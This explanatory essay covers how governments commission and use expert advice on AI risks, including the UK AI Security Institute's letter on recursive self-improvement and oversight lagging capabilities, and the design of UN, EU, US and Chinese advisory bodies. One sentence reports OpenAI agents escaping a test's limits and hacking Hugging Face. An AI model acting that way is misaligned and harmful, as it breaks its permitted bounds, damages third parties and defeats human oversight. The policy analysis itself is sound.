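# How governments gather expert advice on AI risks and turn it into policy

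## What governments have to decide about AI, and who advises them

Governments take advice on artificial intelligence because ministers and legislators must make decisions about a technology that few of them could explain, as they do with vaccines and nuclear power. They have to decide whether a company must show that a model is safe before releasing it, who may check that it is safe, what companies must report when something goes wrong, and how much benefit to give up for how much protection. Advice comes from government scientists, parliamentary staff, the companies that build the systems, and advisory bodies, which assess evidence or recommend action but cannot make binding rules. Much of this advice now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

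The British government recently received evidence and advice about AI and made a decision, all within a few days. On Friday 27 November 2026 a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. The next day the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham asked both what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should be doing. On Sunday the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests and studies advanced AI for the British government, sent Burnham a four-page letter. On Monday he read out two passages from it to the Liaison Committee of the House of Commons, where the chairs of the select committees question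 the Prime Minister. His office published the letter that afternoon, and he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

### What the institute told the Prime Minister

In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, say that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. How far this will go is "highly uncertain", including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the passage as Burnham read it.

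The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes the mechanism as a feedback loop in which more capable AI can do more AI research, which can then produce still more capable AI. AI agents, which are models that complete many-step tasks on their own, write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute also sees reasons progress could slow.

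The letter's figures on speed come from cyber security. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. (Length here normally means the time a human expert would need.) By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. On safety, the Reuters report *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the letter as finding "significant limitations" in current techniques and no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The directors believe that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but write that they "remain highly uncertain".

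These claims deserve different amounts of trust. The doubling times are measurements, but only in one field and on tasks that testers could define and score. The claim about safety techniques is only that they are unproven, which leaves open whether they would fail. The conclusion is a judgment by two well-placed officials.

Measurements of this kind rest on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, often run before its release. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive test conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, because the institute wants to know what an attacker could do with a model. It ran one security challenge 122 times across several models. Repetition matters because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

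### Five jobs between a test result and a rule

Five separate jobs lie between an evaluation and a rule that binds a company.

| Job | What comes out of it | Who does it in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Producing evidence | Test results, incident reports, measurements | AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre, the companies |
| Assessing evidence | A judgment of what the results mean and how sure anyone can be | AISI, select committees, outside expert panels |
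| Deciding | A policy for which somebody answers | The Prime Minister, ministers, the Cabinet committee on AI |
| Making law | Duties that bind companies | Parliament, usually on a bill from ministers |
| Enforcing | Inspections, orders, fines | Regulators and courts |

The line between assessing and deciding is easily blurred. After reading out the passage on recursive self-improvement, Burnham added that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The committee's transcript shows those words outside the quotation, as his own, but the Reuters report attributes them to the letter. Within hours, a politician's comment had been reported as a finding by government scientists, and readers would need the transcript to notice the error.

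One reason to keep testing and policymaking separate is that a body that does both has a motive to find what suits the policy. The American counterpart of AISI is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which press reports now call the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that it is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. None of this shows that anyone has distorted a finding, but it does mean that outsiders would struggle to tell if someone had. AISI is also less independent than its reputation may suggest, since it sits inside government and published the November letter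 at Burnham's request.

Another reason is that the people who test AI systems have no mandate to decide how much danger to accept in return for better health research. Test results can't settle that question, and neither the testers nor company executives were elected to answer it. When Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their research, he was seeking evidence that few other people have. He also asked them what governments should do, which meant taking policy advice from people whose companies the policy would bind. That isn't improper, but governments need to treat such advice differently from the evidence.

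Prime Minister Burnham gave the Liaison Committee four principles for AI: humans keep control of AI and can intervene when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Companies have no obligation to follow these principles until Parliament legislates. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a Burnham government should now deliver it. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her letter followed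 an incident in July in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets.

A regulator has nothing to enforce when commitments are voluntary. In cyber security, by contrast, the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. One argument for not giving AISI such powers is that a company will probably show less to a tester who can fine it. But a tester without powers depends on companies' goodwill, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

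Separation also spreads a small pool of specialists over several bodies, and each handover takes time. Burnham could act on AISI's letter within a day because the institute works so close to the Prime Minister. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) waited longer, complaining to de Zoete in September that a meeting it had requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The case for separation looks strong for enforcement and decisions. If someone outside can see the results and disagree, the case is weaker for producing and assessing evidence, because the people who ran a test often understand its flaws best.

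### Why AI is hard for governments

AI companies hold most of the relevant facts. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in November 2026 on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with writing code accounted for 80% of the acceleration, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying that other companies might use it to develop similar techniques.

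That may be a good reason, but it still leaves a minister with a conclusion and without the grounds for it. Liam Byrne, an MP on the Liaison Committee, asked Burnham about the redactions and whether the companies would go along with his principles. In the transcript that Byrne (2026) posted as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister answered that some people in the companies thought intervention was needed. Salvaggio, who regards recursive self-improvement as speculative, points out that Anthropic was about to list on the stock market and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company can gain from looking powerful to investors and careful to regulators, so it is not obvious which way its evidence will be biased.

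AI capabilities also advance faster than governments typically reach agreements. Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, though he conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every eight months, it will grow about 2.8 times over the twelve months to the summit. If it doubles every five months, it will grow about 5.3 times. Nobody knows whether the trend will hold, but if it does, officials in late 2027 will be negotiating about systems well beyond the ones that AISI described to Burnham.

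The harms from AI range from those that can be counted to those that experts dispute. Risk is the chance of a harm combined with its size, where both can be estimated. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A 2% yearly chance of losing £5 billion is an expected loss of £100 million a year, which a government can compare with the cost of prevention. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes. Multiplying is then of little use, because the result depends almost entirely on whose estimates are used.

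Cybercrime is closer to a measurable risk. In April 2026, two ministers warned businesses in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that new models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Even this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the figure counts reports and organisations may have become quicker to suspect AI. Burnham also said that the speed and nature of the attack on the pensions department indicated the use of AI tools. By the end of the same answer he was "confirming" it, although the investigation was still open.

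Loss of control over AI systems is among the more disputed risks. In his 2025 *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle, then science secretary, told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that their full extent was unknown. AJ Bell reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI poses a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. There is no record of past cases to check such a figure against, so a minister who uses it in a cost-benefit analysis, or enters zero instead, is relying on one person's belief.

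### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The problem of when to act is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, gave the classic account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily but can't yet foresee the effects that would justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, firms, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

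Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency, with exceptions. Governments phased out leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals long after whole industries had come to depend on them. Early control can also be hard if every state fears that its rivals will carry on. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and preferred decisions that are easy to correct.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a version of Collingridge's dilemma that it calls the evidence dilemma. A government that acts before the evidence is clear may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but one that waits may find that it is too late to act. In Collingridge's account, waiting is a problem mainly because society comes to depend on the technology, usually over decades. With AI, the worry is that capabilities could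 advance sharply within months, before anyone has built a defence.

According to Self's *Burnham* (2026), de Zoete and Burnikell warned in AISI's letter that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, a minister who asks for proof before acting has in effect chosen to wait. But the same argument can be made about almost any danger, and it treats missing evidence as a reason to act, so a government cannot use it alone to decide which dangers to take seriously or how much to spend on them. Some measures are easier to justify in the meantime because they produce evidence. A duty to report incidents, or access for independent testers, would give a government useful information even if the feared acceleration never came.

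## Setting the question and choosing the advisory body

A government that wants advice on AI must first write a question, and the wording largely determines the answer. Suppose a minister asks a panel of experts whether frontier models are dangerous. Each expert must decide alone which harm to consider, over how many years, and how likely it must be before "dangerous" applies. One will think of fraud and another of human extinction. They will seem to disagree about the evidence when they have actually answered different questions, and the minister will get a hedged summary that could be used to support almost any policy.

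Now suppose the minister asks which of three measures would most reduce successful cyberattacks on hospitals over the next two years: testing models before release, reporting incidents within 24 hours, or limiting the strongest cyber features to vetted users. Experts who disagree about the size of the danger can still agree on this. If one expects 10 attacks a year and another expects 100, but both think that vetting users would stop half of them and incident reporting a fifth, both will rank vetting above reporting. They will still disagree about whether vetting is worth doing, since one expects it to prevent 5 attacks a year and the other 50, but the minister can see that they differ over how many attacks to expect.

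British ministers learned the dangers of the broad question from their handling of BSE, a cattle disease. In 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged it "most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance for years and left out the warning. In 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new and fatal brain disease in young people. Lord Phillips, who led the public inquiry, found in 2000 that officials had cited the working party's provisional opinion as if it were scientifically certain.

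A narrow question can also fail because whoever drafts the list of measures may leave out the best one, or the option of doing nothing. Governments should ask experts to compare the listed measures, but also let them add options and object to the question.

The content of an expert report also depends on who commissions it. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group to put building up countries' own AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first, so they would presumably have commissioned a different report.

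The instructions a government gives its advisers can partly determine their answer. In October 2026 President Trump set up a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said it would assess risks and opportunities and also prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Scott Kupor, another of its leaders, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that its orders were to avoid any bottleneck on innovation and keep America ahead while finding a safe path. An elected president may set such aims, but advisers with these orders would find it hard to report that slower development was the best measure. If their report doesn't mention slowing down, readers shouldn't take that as a finding against it.

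### What a mandate has to settle

The mandate is the document that sets an advisory body's task and limits. It should specify the scope, the deadline, the body's access to secret information, the terms of publication, and whether the body may recommend policy.

Limits on an advisory body's scope are easy to forget once its report is out. The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to consider only non-military matters. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) therefore leaves out autonomous weapons, as well as the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it touches the military domain. Readers who skip the page on the mandate could take these omissions as a sign that the risks are not a concern.

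A longer deadline allows more careful work, but the advice may be out of date when it arrives. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, compares the AI panel with two older UN-linked bodies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments take six to seven years, and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, whose assessments take three. These long cycles leave time for extensive review of drafts, but AI advances too quickly for them. Even if the length of software task that AI can complete doubled only every seven months, the slowest rate that the UN panel cites, it would double ten times in six years, a thousandfold increase.

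The AI panel will therefore report every year. According to the United Nations (2026), it finished its preliminary report three months after its first meeting, having met once in person for three days and more than 60 times online, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Forty people with other jobs cannot check a whole field in three months as thoroughly as climate scientists do in six years, so the first report is rightly labeled preliminary.

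Access to secrets matters more for AI than for climate, because companies hold so much of the evidence. The UN panel's job is to synthesise existing research, which leaves out whatever companies and security agencies have kept to themselves. A task force under the director of national intelligence is better placed to get that information. But officials with access also need to know what they are supposed to find out. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days with a model before its release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the scheme doesn't say what officials should evaluate in that time, beyond whether the order covers the model.

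Governments and their advisers should agree on publication before anyone knows the results. Burnham published AISI's November letter within a day of receiving it, but that was his choice. The UN panel had full discretion over the content of its report and presented it in open session. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) notes that the American task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Unless the task force's charter requires publication, they can decide how much of its advice the public sees.

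### Pielke's four roles

The remaining item, whether experts may recommend policy, causes the most argument, partly because people confuse several different roles that experts can play. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes four of them, using the example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat in an unfamiliar town.

A pure scientist publishes research and takes no part in the decision, like someone who gives a book on nutrition to a visitor looking for a restaurant. A science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, such as which restaurant is nearest, but offers no opinion on where to go. An issue advocate argues for one restaurant. An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out all the restaurants, with their menus and prices, and lets the visitor choose.

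In AI policy, a researcher who publishes a new way to detect deception in models acts as a pure scientist. AISI acts as a science arbiter when it tells ministers how often a model completes a cyberattack. A company executive who tells a prime minister what the law should be is an issue advocate, and so is a campaigner who wants a ban. An honest broker would compare licensing, compulsory audits, liability for damage and no new law, and estimate how each would affect risk, cost and innovation.

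The right advisory role depends on the kind of disagreement. Pielke's example of an easy case is a tornado heading for a building. Everyone inside wants to survive, so good information about the tornado's path largely settles what to do. His hard case is abortion, where people want different things and more data won't bring them to agree. AI policy includes both kinds. Nobody wants criminals inside a hospital's computers, so a science arbiter can help a great deal there by supplying facts. Deciding how much medical progress to give up for a lower chance of catastrophe is closer to the abortion case.

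Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objects to stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert presents a preferred policy as though the science required it. Readers then don't see that they could accept the evidence and still reject the policy.

The honest broker is the most appealing of these roles and the hardest to fill. Few individuals know all the options well or can describe them all fairly, which is why Pielke gives the job to committees of people who disagree. Even a committee must decide which options to list and which criteria to score them on. If it scores options on cost but not on how much power they give a few companies, its choice of criteria favours some options over others. The committee can at least say who chose the criteria and let critics propose others.

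### Five advisory bodies compared

Governments have tried quite different designs, and no design does well on every count.

| Body | Mandate | Speed | Independence | Route to influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess research on opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policy | Yearly, with briefs in between | High: experts serve in a personal capacity | Presents its findings to UN member states |
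| International AI Safety Report | Synthesise the science on general-purpose AI and its risks | Roughly yearly | Fairly high: experts write it, Britain commissions it | Reputation, and citation by other bodies |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Recommend federal AI policy to the President | 120 days | Low: serving officials lead it | Direct line to the President |
| EU scientific panel | Advise on general-purpose models and raise alerts | Can act at any time | Independent of AI companies, chosen by the European Commission | An alert can set off enforcement |
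| Chinese expert committees and standards bodies | Draft principles and technical standards | Varies | Low: ministries and agencies direct them | Regulators apply the standards |

The General Assembly founded the UN panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Their terms run until February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that those countries wanted governments to have a limited way to guide the panel and that richer countries strongly opposed giving them any. Governments then failed to agree on how the panel should work and passed a vague resolution. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write their own rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval.

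At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) says that this slows the work and lets governments influence which findings the summary stresses or softens. But it also makes it awkward for a government to disown a sentence that its own delegates approved. Nobody outside the AI panel can water down its findings, but no government has endorsed them either. Panel members affirm broad agreement without having to endorse every point, which must have helped them finish on time but makes it hard to tell which findings some of them doubted.

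Oweke warns that complete isolation from governments can make a panel's findings irrelevant to them. The UN panel's audience is already uncertain. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among policy specialists soon after the Geneva meeting. Some thought the report had given governments a useful common diagnosis, while others found the Geneva debate abstract. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless governments renew that mandate, the panel will spend nearly two years of its term without the forum that was meant to receive its reports.

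The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a little more say. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows international negotiations, the British government commissioned the 2026 edition, Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and AISI housed its secretariat. An advisory panel with members from 28 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN helped set the scope and reviewed the drafts. The panel includes China but not the United States. Its members can comment, but the authors control the text, and members cannot vote on each line the way governments can at the IPCC. This arrangement is quick, but it leaves the report dependent on one government's continued interest.

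Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and the UN report cites the *International AI Safety Report* several times. Both warn that safeguards lag behind capabilities, but a minister should give their agreement less weight than agreement between two independent reports.

The Super Intelligence Force has the shortest route to a decision. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period with a deadline of 12 February 2027. It agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas of risk: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of the models themselves. The council will have to finish that report well before the deadline for it to shape the recommendations.

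Officials can recommend actions their own agencies can take, and can start on them before the report is written. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under-secretary of defence and a vice-chair of the task force, will build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents. Nobody discussed new laws or rules at the first meeting. Curi describes Cabinet factions that disagree sharply about regulation, and the task force has to reconcile them. Its report is therefore likely to show what those factions could agree on, which may differ from what the evidence supports.

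The EU took a narrower approach and gave its scientists a legal way to prompt regulators to act. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the Commission appoints a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI companies. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter duties. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or require the company to reduce the risk. It can also ask a company for information at the panel's request, a way of getting evidence that the UN panel doesn't have.

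An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, so officials can decline if they disagree with the panel or want to avoid a quarrel with a large company. The alert still makes inaction harder to justify, because officials would be ignoring a reasoned warning from experts the Commission appointed. The system works best when a danger appears in a particular model, and is less useful for slow or diffuse harms, such as the loss of entry-level jobs, which no single model causes.

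In China, experts mostly advise from inside the state. In 2019 the science ministry set up an expert committee on AI governance, which published eight broad principles that year and a set of ethical norms in 2021. Standards committees do more detailed work. One of them, TC260, deals with cyber security standards and works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In 2024 TC260 published a document telling providers of generative AI to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to show that at least 90% of sampled answers were acceptable. The document was not a law, but providers of public chatbots have to register with the regulator, and officials used the document to judge their applications.

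Few advisers elsewhere see their work become a requirement so directly, but the public cannot easily separate what the experts found from what the state wanted. TC260's technical standard includes tests for leaks of personal data, but it also reflects a political choice: its first category of unacceptable answers covers content that violates "core socialist values".

### Should scientists recommend policy?

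According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. If the panel called for a licence for every frontier model, for example, governments opposed to licensing would have a motive to attack its findings on risk as well. The United States, where companies build many of the leading models, had already voted against the panel's appointment.

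The best precedent, described by Velasco and colleagues, is UNSCEAR, the scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation that the UN General Assembly set up in 1955. UNSCEAR assesses doses and dangers but sets no standards, and Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with preserving its authority for nearly seven decades. Regulators such as the International Atomic Energy Agency base safety standards on its findings, and Velasco and colleagues list this reliance on others to act as one of its weaknesses. No international agency does that for AI, so a panel that only assessed the evidence would have no such regulator to act on its findings.

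Decision-makers need somebody to compare their options. A minister who reads that methods for controlling AI lag behind its capabilities learns that there is a problem, but still has to choose between licensing, audits, liability and waiting. If independent experts don't compare these options, companies and campaign groups will, each with a preferred result already in mind.

Advisory bodies also find it hard to stay silent on policy. The UN panel's preliminary report describes platforms for dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists as "critical", and a platform at the UN as "one promising option". It calls the existing venues partial and ad hoc, but does not examine what a UN platform would cost or how it might fail. In the UN's press release, Secretary-General António Guterres used the report to urge leaders to act "without delay". All this leans towards a policy without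 the comparison readers need to judge it, which Pielke would probably see as a mild case of stealth advocacy.

Much of the dispute goes away if comparing options and choosing one are treated as separate jobs. The IPCC assesses strategies for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, and leaves each government to choose. The UN panel describes its own mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which seems to allow the same approach. Its bigger problem may be a lack of evidence. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and concluded that the evidence of their real-world effectiveness was thin. It plans a separate brief on the subject. Even a comparison full of gaps would be useful, since a minister ought to know if nobody has measured whether a favoured policy works.

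Advisory bodies that need the trust of rival states have a strong reason not to recommend policies, but few bodies have a strong reason not to compare them. Recommendations are less risky within one country, because a minister can reject them and answer to parliament for doing so. In 2025, California's expert working group proposed principles for regulating frontier models, and legislators drew on them for a state law the same year. Experts can reduce the risk by publishing their findings separately from their advice, so that people who dislike the advice can still use the findings.

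### Which body suits which question

If a minister wants to know what a particular model can do, the right adviser is a science arbiter with hands-on access to it, such as AISI. A large international panel would take too long and would have to rely on published tests. For a survey of what scientists know and where they disagree, the *International AI Safety Report* is a good example to follow, and most countries can read it instead of commissioning their own. The UN design is worth its extra cost when rival governments need a set of facts they all accept, for instance before negotiating a treaty.

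To deal with a sudden danger in one product, a government needs a standing panel with the right to issue alerts, like the EU's. Governments that copy this model should consider requiring the regulator to answer each alert publicly within a fixed time, because alerts offer little protection if officials can quietly ignore them.

Standards committees work well when people already agree on the aim and the remaining question is technical, such as how many times to repeat a test. They are a poor choice for questions of value, because few citizens read technical standards and the affected companies have strong reason to help write them.

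A government choosing between several policies needs an honest broker when the public is divided over what it wants, and none of these five bodies has that as its main job. The nearest models are the offices that some parliaments keep to study technology. A government without one could appoint a temporary committee of people who disagree, give it a list of options that it may add to, and forbid it to choose among them.

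Task forces of officials are the quickest way to coordinate agencies whose policies already conflict. But officials are poor judges of whether their own agencies' policies are needed, so someone else should assess the evidence first. The White House has partly done this by asking the President's science advisers for a separate report on risk. If it publishes that report before the task force makes its recommendations, Congress and the public can see where the officials departed from it and ask why.

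## Choosing the experts and handling conflicts of interest

After a government defines a panel's task, it has to choose the members. Doing this well means listing the knowledge the panel needs, inviting nominations, checking candidates for conflicts of interest, balancing disciplines and views, publishing the reasons for the choices, and replacing members over time.

A panel judging whether AI companies' safeguards against cyberattacks are good enough needs people who have trained models, people who break into computer systems for a living, someone who has run a hospital's network, and probably an economist. If ministers start with names instead of the expertise they need, they will tend to pick famous machine-learning researchers, who may know nothing about hospitals. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) listed eight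 areas of expertise, from testing models to measuring the computing power used to train them. Candidates had to prove expertise in at least one and have a PhD or equivalent experience.

An open call brings in people officials have never heard of. The UN's call for panel members was open for five weeks in autumn 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the applicants to the General Assembly. The FAQ lists the selection criteria but doesn't explain why he preferred these 40. Publishing a sentence on what each member adds would help outsiders notice what the panel lacks.

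Officials can most easily balance a panel on things they can count. The EU panel has at most three nationals of any country, and the UN panel has 19 women and 21 men. Neither panel has a rule about balancing opinions on disputed questions, such as how likely people are to lose control of AI. The European Commission also lists Yoshua Bengio, who already links the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, as a member of its own panel, so the EU's advice isn't fully independent of theirs either.

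Members of the EU panel serve renewable two-year terms, and members of the UN panel serve three-year terms. Rotation matters more in AI than in most fields because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly. But both bodies appointed all their members at once, and if they also replace them all at once, they will lose most of their experience. Staggered terms would avoid this.

### American, European and UN rules

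| | US advisory committees | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be balanced | Points of view and functions | Expertise, nationality, gender | Discipline, nationality, gender |
| Employees of AI companies | Allowed | Barred during their term | Allowed, at most two from one employer |
| Members' interests | Usually confidential reports | Public declarations | Disclosure, with no duty to publish |
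| Openness | Public meetings and papers, with exceptions | Public opinions and hearing conclusions, with exceptions | Left largely to the panel |

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders who advise the federal government. Their membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view, and they must announce their meetings, open them to the public and release their papers. Company employees can serve under the Act. Someone appointed for personal expertise usually counts as a temporary government employee and needs a waiver to work on matters that affect their own finances. Someone appointed to represent an industry speaks openly for it and doesn't need a waiver.

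These rules were tested on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission met in private until 2020, when a federal judge ruled in a privacy group's lawsuit that the Act applied to it. Open meetings let the public see what the executives were recommending but didn't change who was on the commission. The Act also exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, so the Super Intelligence Force can meet in private as long as it has no outside members.

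The EU is much stricter about company ties. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their term. The application form asks about the past five years of jobs, consultancy and research funding, including money that went to the candidate's institution. It also covers patents, the interests of close family, and current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company. If a candidate declares an interest, officials can reject them, or appoint them but keep them out of particular discussions, drafts or votes.

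Such rules cover only the body they were written for. In June 2026, two days after announcing its carefully screened panel, the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, an adviser on industrial AI. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reports that Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules weeks before. "They fought hard against AI rules for themselves," said Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament. A personal adviser to the Commission's president may well have more influence than any of the panel's 60 scientists.

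Governments at the UN both strengthened and narrowed the disclosure rule during negotiations. An early draft by the United Nations (2025) encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The next United Nations draft (2025) required disclosure but dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived". The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept both changes. It has no rule on who examines the disclosures or when a member must step aside. It allows at most two members per employer, which stops any one company from dominating, but in theory 20 companies could fill all 40 seats.

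### When the experts depend on the companies

Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that make them, own shares in those companies or take research money from them. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Governments will therefore find very few advisers who have built such a model and never taken money from an AI company.

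A government could exclude anyone with current ties to AI companies, as the EU does. This rule is easy to check and to explain to the public. It still leaves subtler ties, since a professor whose laboratory is funded by company grants can serve if officials see no conflict. It also allows former employees, who bring useful experience. One member of the EU panel, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. But former employees may still own shares, and their knowledge of a company's work quickly becomes outdated.

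Governments can also let people with ties to companies serve, but require them to disclose those ties and step aside when their interests are at stake. This works well for a medicines regulator, where a member with shares in one drug company can leave the room while colleagues discuss its drug. On an AI panel, an employee of a frontier company has a stake in almost every item, including licensing, liability and audits, and would have to miss most of the meeting.

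Disclosure alone can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which students estimated the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid more when the student's estimate was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. The students allowed for the bias, but not by enough. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. The experiment differs from a scientific panel, whose members can challenge one another, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

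A panel can also hear from companies without making them members. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended that the UN bar people with current industry or government ties from the main expert committee but give companies an advisory council that would meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts. They wanted companies' input because people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". They would also have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. The EU similarly puts companies on a separate Advisory Forum, which in November elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

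The remaining option is to pay for expertise that doesn't depend on companies. The EU pays panel members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but otherwise they do the work alongside their regular jobs. Full independence from companies would require salaries that compete with theirs, as well as computing power for experiments. This funding would also make the experts dependent on whoever provides it, usually a government with its own policies to defend. They would still be better placed to judge a company's safety claims than people on that company's payroll.

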